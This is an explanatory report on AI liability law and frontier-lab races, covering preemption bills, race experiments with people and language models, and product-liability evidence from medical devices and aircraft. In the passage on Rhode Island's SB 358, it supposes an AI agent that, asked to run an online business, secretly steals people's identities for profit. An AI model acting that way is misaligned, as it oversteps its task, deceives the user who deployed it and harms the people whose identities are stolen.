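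In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that when one lab can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. Riskier labs would pay larger shares. Labs would then have a reason to monitor each other and share safety techniques. Friedman compares this to the mutual insurers that many large American law firms have set up despite competing for clients.

In the example where only the leader can pay, Friedman's rule would keep the leader in the race because it would owe damages whichever lab caused the disaster and could no longer avoid them by withdrawing. But safety would return only to 0.1, the level without liability, because the rival would still pay nothing. The leader's payment has little effect on its choice, for much the same reason that a shared catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model. Any further safety improvement from Friedman's proposal would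 therefore have to come from monitoring and cooperation, which this calculation leaves out.

### Foreign rivals

Courts commonly apply the law of the place where the harm happened, so a Chinese lab that sells its model in the United States can face the same claims for harm there as an American lab. It can't easily avoid that liability without giving up American customers. This reduces the disadvantage American labs may have against rivals that can ignore American courts. The disadvantage would be clearer if American labs also had to pay American damages for harm in other countries, where their rivals paid less.

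In practice, jurisdiction is harder to settle. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the dispute raised questions about which country's courts and law would apply. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. The company would probably be liable at home for bad advice, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A Chinese lab might benefit from the same uncertainty if an American company built a product on a model the lab had released for anyone to download.

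Some foreign labs may not need the American market. A lab with no American assets and a government that wants it to win is judgment-proof in American courts, however much money it has. Chinese law only partly substitutes for American liability. Weil told Labenz, after a day's research, that China's basic rules of negligence and product liability resemble American ones. But Chinese courts award less for pain and suffering, and fewer lawyers work for a share of the damages, so victims bring fewer cases.

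Weil also argued that the United States had a large enough lead to accept some delay, and that export controls on chips would probably widen that lead. Recent measurements suggest the lead is fairly short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Neither figure includes models that labs keep for internal use.

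Gan's estimate of the value of a head start gives a rough idea of how much a delay matters. Applied to two labs, it gives a leader three months ahead a 55.6% chance of winning, and one six and a half months ahead a 62% chance. Each month of delay would lower the three-month leader's chance by about two percentage points.

Modest damages would cause much less delay than that. If a lab's effort is proportional to its net prize and its speed is proportional to its effort, an expected liability of 1% of the prize would add five or six days to an 18-month race. An expected liability of about 14% of the prize would use up a three-month lead. These rough calculations don't come from the cited papers, but they suggest that fear of foreign rivals is a weak objection to liability on its present scale. It is a stronger objection to damages large enough to make a lab much safer.

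### The dispute over a federal override

In the United States, most tort law is state law, which a federal override would displace for at least some harms or duties. The law scholar Kevin Frazier defended a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules, which the House included in a budget bill in 2025. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) summarizes his reasons and replies to them. Frazier argues that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers most. He also thinks judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply such rules consistently, and that norms for AI are still too unsettled for existing tort law.

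The lottery model supports part of Frazier's argument. If two labs must pay the same fixed cost to follow fifty sets of rules, that cost takes a larger share of the smaller prize, and the leader's chance of winning rises. Weil replies that strict liability has no such compliance cost, because a lab can ask in every state whether its system is safe enough to justify the damages it might owe. States can still differ on damages and proof, but their basic negligence rules are already similar.

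Weil also thinks that disagreement about AI risk is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator must decide in advance how dangerous a system is, whereas damages depend on the harm it causes. This argument is weaker for catastrophes whose damages no lab could pay, and for a race that ends before courts decide the first cases.

He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that shows the kind of rule he wants. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities to make money. If neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, the developer would be liable. The victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, but not that the developer had been careless.

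Weil is open to federal liability rules, which could be more uniform and include insurance requirements. He objects to removing state liability without replacing it. Doing so would treat all domestic labs alike, so it probably wouldn't change their ranking much, but it would remove any minimum level of safety that liability had provided.

### Where the proposals stand

Congress dropped the ten-year moratorium, and later proposals are narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft spared state laws of general applicability, which ordinarily include negligence law.

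In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrows the override further. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Her office explained in a later release that states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The government could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. A violation that lasted a year would cost at most $3.65 billion, or about 0.4% of a $1 trillion prize, so the power to stop a deployment would probably matter more than the fine.

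In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, another sponsor, defended the bill as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the override and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on July 23. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

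Senate negotiators have worked on a broader draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care could support negligence claims, but its effect on damages would depend on whether victims could sue or only the government could enforce it. A House Democrat has proposed making it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

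States have so far agreed more on transparency than on damages. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to require safety reporting from frontier developers. Illinois also added mandatory independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, so state rules in this area do not yet vary much.

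Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage (Fortune, 2026). The protection would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it. The bill went to the Senate's panel on AI and social media in February and had moved no further by April.

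Under SB 3444, only reckless or malicious labs would still owe damages for catastrophes, so careful labs would not be at a disadvantage. But the bill would have the same effect as a lenient negligence standard in the extended Armstrong race. A trailing lab could cut safety to just above the level a jury would call reckless without risking damages, and the leader would have to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

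## Experiments with people and language models in a race

Most of the models so far assume that labs choose whatever earns them most, or at least imitate labs that earn more. To test whether real people do the same, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of people to play a short version of the many-round race that Han and colleagues had studied in theory.

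### A race between two people

Each player represents a company developing a technology. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move takes a player 1 step forward and an Unsafe move takes them 1.5 steps. Each player also earns a small amount in each round, which depends on both players' choices.

| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
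| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so players don't know which round will be the last. The expected length is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 units, and players who tie split it.

Unsafe moves bring a risk of a setback that wipes out everything a player has earned in the race. Only a winner, or two players who tie, can suffer a setback. Its probability is the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe times a fixed maximum, which is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of losing everything.

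The setback resembles a penalty on the winner. As in the extended Armstrong race, a loser owes nothing however reckless it was, and a winner is more likely to pay if it took more safety shortcuts. The winner can lose the prize plus the small round payments, so the liability ratio is between about 1.1 and 1.2 in a nine-round race.

The setback in the game differs from damages in that nobody is harmed and nobody receives the money the winner loses. Players also see their exact risk on the screen, whereas a lab has to guess what a court will decide, and the court may decide wrongly. Players can always pay, because the setback takes only what they have won. These conditions are nearly ideal for deterrence, and the penalties are severe. A player who wins by always playing Unsafe under the 90% maximum expects to lose 90% of their earnings, compared with 1% of the prize in the earlier examples with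 a 1% accident risk.

### How people played

People chose Unsafe more often than not in all three groups. From the second round onward, they did so 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting it. They expected more Safe play at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

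They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model had predicted. This group played Unsafe significantly more often than the other two in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in a regression that controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups played on different dates and differed in make-up, with South Africans accounting for 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The comparison is therefore weaker than it would be if participants had been randomly assigned to a risk level.

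The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after their predictions failed. In the strongest of these findings, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had just played Unsafe as after the rival had just played Safe. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs instead of retaliation. Another regression in the paper allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, and its estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

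The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result is significant only if the regression also includes the player's first move. The sums of the paper's coefficients suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Theory does not always predict that the player who is behind will be more reckless, either. In Stowe's model, the leader has more reason to cheat when audits are unlikely.

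Everyone in the experiment had one rival and competed for the same prize, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) varied the competition by comparing contests of two and eight players, and contests in which small differences in performance mattered more or less. People were particularly likely to take risks when there were eight players and small differences mattered more. Gan's model also gives reason to worry about this combination.

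### The most profitable reply

A player who wanted only to earn as much as possible might play almost the same way whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The table shows expected earnings in a nine-round race for a player who knows how many Unsafe moves the rival will make. These figures are calculated from the rules of the game and are not experimental results.

| Rival's Unsafe moves | Player's Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
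| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 0 | 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 0 | 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 108 | 69 | 46 |
| 5 | 9 | 108 | 48 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 9 | 9 | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the prize at little risk. Against a rival who makes five Unsafe moves, which is close to what people did, the best reply is to make six, whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. If the rival always plays Unsafe, the best reply at 60% is to do the same. At 90%, it is better to play Unsafe eight times out of nine and Safe once, finishing half a step behind and avoiding the setback by losing.

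The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% is therefore not very surprising. When the penalty grows with the number of Unsafe moves, a player usually does better by being slightly more reckless than the rival, and a higher maximum risk does little to change this. It does increase how much the two players lose by failing to cooperate. If both make five Unsafe moves, each expects 43 units at a maximum risk of 60% and 32 at 90%, compared with 59 if both always play Safe.

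The paper's evolutionary model gives a very different prediction. It keeps the imitation and the three strategies of Han's race (always Safe, always Unsafe, and starting Safe before copying the rival's last move). It adds a fourth strategy, which starts Unsafe and then copies in the same way.

With strong imitation, players almost always choose Unsafe when the risk is 10% or 60%, but almost never when it is 90%. At 90%, the copier that starts Safe does best. It earns 59 against itself, and against a rival who always plays Unsafe, it falls half a step behind and avoids the setback. Always playing Safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move.

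People showed no such sudden change. Fernández Domingos and Han can roughly match people's behaviour, but only by adding a lot of noise to the model. Under the paper's formula, a player who compares their strategy with one earning 50 units more switches to it only 62% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The model may be right about where restraint is the better strategy without explaining how people choose.

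### From £2 to a company

The prize was worth £2, and people received another £2 for taking part. Stakes this small can show whether people respond to the design of a penalty, but not how large damages would have to be to slow a lab competing for $1 trillion. Someone playing for £2 may enjoy winning more than they mind losing the money, or may not think hard about the odds.

A company could pay people to do the calculation in the table, so it might respond to penalties more precisely than the participants did, though in this game that would often mean staying just ahead of its rival. A company also has to consider its owners, insurers and reputation. But the participants played only one race, so they could not learn from a setback, and labs may not get a second race either.

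A company's penalty may also not fall on the managers who chose to cut corners. Wu and Bayer studied this problem in their laboratory contest. Each team had a contestant who did the work and a manager who received a third of the winnings. Both said whether they wanted to cheat, and the computer picked one answer at random. Cheating made the contestant's effort twice as effective and had a 25% chance of being caught. Teams competed for shares of 90 units over 20 rounds, with fines of 40, 55 or 65 units.

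The table shows how often people wanted to cheat. When the team shared the fine, the manager paid a third of it.

| Fine | Contestants, if they pay it all | Managers, if they pay nothing | Contestants, if shared | Managers, if shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 34% | 86% | 51% | 74% |
| 55 | 45% | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| 65 | 42% | 80% | 50% | 56% |

Raising the fine from 40 to 65 units increased the expected fine from 11% to 18% of the prize but did not reduce cheating among contestants who paid the whole fine. Wu and Bayer had expected no change because, in theory, even the lowest fine should stop these contestants from cheating altogether, but more than a third of them still wanted to cheat. Managers responded much more clearly to having some of their own money at stake, although contestants cheated more when they paid less of the fine. Sharing a fine of 65 lowered the overall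 cheating rate by 11 percentage points in the last ten rounds, a marginally significant result, but had no clear effect in earlier rounds.

Contestants also seemed to care about winning for its own sake. Their effort averaged 16.5 to 18.9 units in the four main versions of the experiment, while theory predicts 13.3 to 15. If lab leaders are similarly competitive, damages will deter them less than a model based on money alone predicts.

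The form of a penalty can matter as well as its size. In a doctoral thesis, Wu (2019) had groups of three people compete in three successive contests in which they could cheat. One version of the experiment had no penalty. The other three each had a different penalty for anyone caught cheating: losing that contest's winnings, being banned from the next contest, or forfeiting a pension fund built up from part of their winnings. Wu set the penalties so that the expected loss was the same from all three.

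The pension fund deterred cheating clearly better than the ban and slightly better than the fine. The ban failed mainly because it doesn't deter someone who is about to stop competing. A ban on entering the next race would have the same weakness if the first race decides everything. The fund is closer to Tan's deposit, since the competitor already does not hold the money when the cheating is detected. But Wu's competitors earned money in every contest, and a lab in a winner-take-all race may have little to set aside until it has won.

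### Language models in the same game

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap stand-ins for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through the same two-player race, with each model playing both companies. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

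The table gives results by risk level for five of the models. The figures for people leave out the first round, and those for the evolutionary model assume strong imitation.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
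| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the penalty became more likely, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply. It played Unsafe almost every time at a 10% chance of a penalty and almost never at 90%, and its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it rarely played Unsafe at 60% either. If both players always make the same move, this pattern earns them the most, because two Unsafe players expect 61 units each at 10% but only 27 at 60%, compared with 59 for two Safe players.

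GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but different factors predicted its moves. In a statistical model of each player's next move, the rival's last move carries 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people on this measure, at 51%, but played Unsafe less than half as often. Testing a liability rule on any one of these language models could therefore give a misleading picture of how people would respond.

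Wording could affect play more than the penalty did. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the five models they tested this way. The increase was 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano, whose Unsafe play fell by only one point when the maximum risk was raised from 10% to 90%.

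They also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that more labs make a race more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the round payments.

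A language model may also make sensible-looking moves without following the race. Pham and colleagues checked for this in an eighth model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out the state of the race after a new move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. The researchers did not run this check on the other seven models, so it is unclear how many of those could track who was ahead.

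## How product liability has changed firms' research and products

The people in these experiments had only a few pounds at stake, but companies in other industries have faced lawsuits worth millions of dollars, and economists have measured how their research and products changed. The debate is usually about whether liability discourages innovation or steers it towards safety. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was extreme and uncertain enough to hold innovation back, and campaigners for limits on lawsuits often make the same argument. Economists normally regard slower innovation as harmful, but in an AI race supporters of liability may want it, provided that the dangerous part of the work slows down.

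Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, use a simple model to show why the effect could go either way. A firm sells a product that has begun to attract lawsuits, and it could launch a safer one if it spent an extra R on development. The lawsuits lower the value that each customer places on the old product by Δ. Each customer who keeps using it also brings an expected legal cost of ρL, the chance of a claim times its cost. With n customers, lawsuits make the firm more likely to launch the new product if

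n(Δ + ρL) > R

and less likely if R is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 customers, Δ is $200 and ρL is $300. Lawsuits then encourage the launch if the extra development costs less than $50 million. The model leaves out the money and attention that a lawsuit diverts from research, so only data can settle the direction of the effect.

### Insurance costs and research spending

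W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore made the first large comparison in a 1993 paper. They found that large American manufacturers with higher product liability insurance costs in the mid-1980s spent more on research. Viscusi later explained that this link weakens and then reverses as liability costs rise relative to sales, so firms with very high liability costs spend less on research.

The comparison can't show whether liability costs affect research or research affects liability costs. Viscusi and Moore also found that industries with fast technological change had high liability costs relative to sales. New products may attract more lawsuits, in which case research would raise liability costs.

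Courts may also be harder on unfamiliar products. Viscusi asked a group of state judges whether a company should sell an old drug or a new one. The old drug had a known death rate of one in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. The new drug was safer on average, yet 57% of the judges chose the old one.

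Galasso and Luo cite the 1993 paper as evidence against the claim that liability discourages innovation, while Viscusi stresses that the effect reverses as liability rises and concludes that very high liability shuts innovation down. Both readings are consistent with the paper's results, and which one applies to an industry depends on how large its liability costs are relative to its earnings.

### Customers who fear lawsuits

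Liability can also affect research through customers. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied state laws that cap damages for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or dropped such caps. With a cap in place, a state's inventors applied for about 14% fewer medical device patents, or roughly four fewer a year in a typical state.

Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make lawsuits less likely. In their model, a doctor adopts a new device if

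extra benefit to patients > H × extra risk,

where H is the expected cost to the doctor when a treatment goes wrong. A cap lowers H. Doctors then become readier to adopt devices that work better but carry more risk, and less willing to adopt devices whose main attraction is safety. The second effect outweighs the first when existing treatments are risky enough.

The data fit this account fairly well. Patents fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly at all in dentistry and optics. There was no significant change in patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which the caps should not have affected, or in the most and least valuable medical patents.

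Most of the caps covered injuries of every kind, so they may have reduced the liability of device makers as well as doctors. But a maker's liability depends largely on where its patients live, whereas the fall in patents was mostly among inventors in the states that passed the caps, some of whom were practising doctors. It is therefore more likely that the caps reduced patenting through their effect on doctors.

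### A supplier leaves the market

In the 1980s Vitek made a popular jaw implant. The chemical company DuPont supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned only a few thousand dollars in total. The implants began to break up inside patients. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients turned to DuPont, which faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. The company stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Other large suppliers also left the market after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

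Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the makers' own legal troubles and patients' fears could explain a fall in patenting. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants were 36% lower than if they had kept pace with those for other devices. American inventors cut back more than foreign ones, who could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Hospital data, though coarse, showed no significant drop in implant operations relative to other operations. Both findings suggest that the shortage of materials mattered more than weak demand.

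The suppliers' own research hardly changed. Patents for the polymers involved did not fall relative to those for other chemicals, even at DuPont. Implants were a tiny market for these companies, so they lost little by leaving it.

Galasso and Luo model this choice. If a supplier's expected liability is half the most that any implant maker would pay for the material, the supplier raises its price by half and sells half as much to implant makers. If its expected liability is more than any implant maker would pay, it stops selling to them. The supplier keeps investing in research as long as its other markets cover the cost.

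Congress exempted most suppliers of implant materials from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. New sources of material may also have helped. Patenting did not rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo estimate that patients, hospitals and firms lost $4.1 billion a year or more. This estimate does not fully account for the benefit of keeping faulty devices off the market.

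### Device makers during a lawsuit

DuPont was a supplier that hardly depended on the product that caused the harm. The 2024 paper covers lawsuits against the makers themselves. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, recording the years in which each company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device in each narrow product category. They matched these records with 37 mass lawsuits, in which federal courts grouped similar claims before a single judge. The lawsuits involved about 215,000 claims against 16 of the companies, in 28 of more than 2,000 categories.

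The main test compares a company's applications in a category during a lawsuit with those in the same category at other times. It controls for industry-wide trends and the number of reported problems with the devices. In years without a lawsuit, companies applied to sell a new device in these categories 37% of the time. A lawsuit lowered that rate by 13 to 16 percentage points, or about 40%. By a rough calculation not in the paper, this lengthens the average gap between years with a new application from under three years to between four and five.

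Lawsuits typically lasted about seven years. Applications fell soon after a lawsuit began and stayed low until it ended, however long it took. They returned to their earlier level from about the second year after it ended. The time needed to make a device safer doesn't explain why applications recovered only after the case was over. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies hold back because plaintiffs may use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. If so, a lawsuit can delay the safety improvements that liability ought to encourage.

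The fall also occurred at companies that had not lost their lawsuits. It looked smaller for those that won and larger for those that lost, but there were too few of these cases to rule out chance. Most of the lawsuits were settled or still pending.

The table shows how far the effect spread, measured by changes in the chance that a company applies to sell a new device in a given year.

| Company | Product category | Change |
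| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendant | Litigated category | −16 points |
| Other companies | Litigated category | −6 points |
| Defendant | Closely related categories | No significant change |
| Defendant | More distant categories in the same medical specialty | +5 points |
| Other companies | Closely related categories | No significant change |

The defendants seem to have moved some effort to other products instead of slowing down everywhere. In the litigated category, they slowed more than their rivals, who also slowed. Galasso and Luo contrast the rivals' slowdown with a 2019 study by Ball and colleagues, in which a product recall at one company led its rivals to launch more products. A recall removes a competitor's product, whereas a mass lawsuit may make every company in the market worry that it will be sued next.

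Patenting did not fall during the lawsuits. By one measure it rose, but the rise is uncertain because the match between product categories and patent classes is imprecise. The companies appear to have kept doing research while they delayed bringing new devices to market.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the fall

A failing product could both lead to lawsuits and discourage its maker from launching another like it, so Galasso and Luo looked for differences in litigation unrelated to how well a product was doing.

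From 1999 to 2019, an obscure FDA programme let makers of about 100 kinds of device report problems in bulk. The agency kept these reports, eventually 5.8 million of them, in a database that the public could not see. Lawyers search the FDA's public records for possible cases, but they could not search these, so two devices with equally many problems could face different risks of a lawsuit. The number of lawsuits rose with the number of public reports but not with the number of hidden ones. Galasso and Luo then used only the differences in litigation that came from hidden reporting, and again found that lawsuits reduced new applications. They got the same result when they compared companies that probably knew about the programme from the start with companies that probably didn't.

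The other difference came from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law overrides many state liability claims against devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Makers of devices that had passed only a lighter review could still face such claims. After the ruling, lawsuits over the strictly reviewed devices became rarer relative to those over other high-risk devices. The remaining lawsuits no longer reduced new applications, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing mistakes rather than design. Galasso and Luo used the ruling in the same way as the hidden reports, and the result was again negative.

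All three estimates are too large to take literally, because they imply that a lawsuit lowers the chance of a new application by 109 to 353 percentage points, and no chance can fall by more than 100. Galasso and Luo see this as a sign that the 40% figure may be too low, but the estimates are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Public reports may also discourage launches directly, by making doctors wary of a whole type of device, and in the tests based on hidden reports, that would show up as an effect of lawsuits. A stricter version of the main test, which allows a separate trend for each company's work in each narrow field, gives a fall of about 10 percentage points that is only marginally significant. The true effect could therefore be well below 40%.

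Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk device categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been holding back some of the riskier devices. Galasso and Luo argue that the threat of liability is generally associated with more research, but they rely on the insurance comparison and the study of doctors, neither of which isolates the effect of a firm's own liability.

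### Whether the products became safer

Devices that companies introduced during a lawsuit drew fewer problem reports than those from before it, and devices from after the lawsuit drew fewer still. The share of reports involving injury or death was also lower, by 21 percentage points for devices from during the lawsuit and 47 points for those from after it. The FDA's data don't show how many people used each device, so lower sales may explain some of the fall in reports. The share of serious reports doesn't depend on sales in the same way, but it would also fall if doctors stopped using these devices on their sickest patients.

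Patents offer a check that doesn't depend on sales. Patents that mentioned safety or faults made up 6.6% of the sample. During lawsuits, their share of companies' filings in the affected fields rose by 1.7 percentage points, then returned to its old level when the case ended. This modest increase fits the idea that liability redirects research.

Publicity may explain part of this effect. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that news coverage of CT scanner accidents increased innovation across the industry, especially in features that reduce radiation. A lawsuit brings both bad publicity and the threat of damages, and the device data can't show how much each contributed.

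Viscusi doubts that product liability does much for safety. He compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no significant difference in risks such as toxic chemical accidents, chemical releases into water and accidental deaths. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that state limits on liability led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Both comparisons are fairly weak evidence, because states that limit lawsuits may differ in other ways that affect accidents.

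His evidence on juries includes a case in which jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch, after the company had compared the cost of changing the latch with the benefit. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for such an analysis even though the company placed the same value on lives as the government's road safety agency. This supports the earlier concern that a lab's safety tests could become evidence against it.

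### Small aircraft after 1994

The evidence from small aircraft concerns the people who use a product. American manufacturers could once be sued over any plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s that were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna and Beech soon returned to the market and production rose, though nobody can be sure how much of the recovery was due to the law.

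Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study safety. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but its design stays the same, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from how owners and pilots behave. They compared planes on either side of the limit, using a sample of 20,000 planes from records covering 1982 to 2003.

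The chance of an aircraft accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution summary of the published results. Pilots and owners had more reason to be careful once they couldn't sue the manufacturer. Pilots flew less, especially at night, and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Owners retired more old planes.

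This doesn't show that manufacturers would build equally safe planes without liability. The law kept them liable for a new plane's first 18 years, and the study holds the design fixed. The law also kept manufacturers liable for injuries to people not aboard, as AVweb's *GARA* notes. Those people could do little to prevent a crash, so taking away their right to sue would have had no such benefit.

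### What carries over to an AI race

Liability most clearly deterred firms when it was far larger than their earnings from the product, as it was for DuPont. Galasso and Luo suggest that vaccine makers left the market in the 1970s and 1980s for a similar reason, since their profits were small compared with their potential liability. Viscusi and Moore also find a negative effect only when liability costs are very high relative to sales. A leading AI lab has much less reason to leave the market than DuPont had, because its prize is huge and its expected liability is probably small in comparison.

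A delay also costs a lab much more than it costs most device makers. A company that postpones a new hip implant loses some sales, but it can return to the market after the lawsuit. By the earlier estimate from Gan's figures, each month of delay lowers the chance of winning by about two percentage points for a lab with a three-month lead. If the prize is $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $20 billion. In the earlier example, with a 1% accident risk and damages of $1 trillion, the winner's total expected liability is $10 billion. A lab that cared only about money would therefore not accept a one-month delay for extra testing, even if the testing removed all the danger. This calculation is not in any of the cited papers.

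The lawsuits are also slow. If a case against an AI lab took seven years, as the device cases typically did, the race might end long before the case did. Device makers slowed down soon after a lawsuit began, so a lab might also react early, but the device makers had no winner-take-all prize to lose by waiting.

Liability might also delay labs' public releases without slowing the research that decides the race. Device makers facing litigation launched fewer products but filed as many patents as before, and labs might respond the same way. This fits the worry that liability would encourage labs to keep their best models for internal use. But releases bring in money for research, so a long delay could still slow a lab that depended on its sales.

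DuPont's withdrawal suggests that liability could also deprive the public of some useful products without making an AI race safer. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might abandon risky uses, because many of their customers are start-ups that could go bankrupt after an accident. A company that makes AI chips is unlikely to stop selling to labs that provide much of its income. But a lab also supplies start-ups that build medical or legal services on its models. If one of these services exposed the lab to large claims and brought in little revenue, the lab could stop supplying it and keep developing its models just as fast.

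Much of the pressure for safety in these studies came from customers. Doctors paid for devices that protected them from lawsuits, and in the 2024 model customers value a product less once they learn of its dangers. The same could happen with AI if hospitals or law firms had to pay for a model's mistakes. But when the victims are bystanders, customers may not care about the danger, and Δ in the model could be close to zero. In the earlier example, lawsuits would then lead a firm to spend at most $30 million on a safer version, down from $50 million. If victims also had trouble tracing the harm to the product, ρ would be lower and the maximum would fall further.

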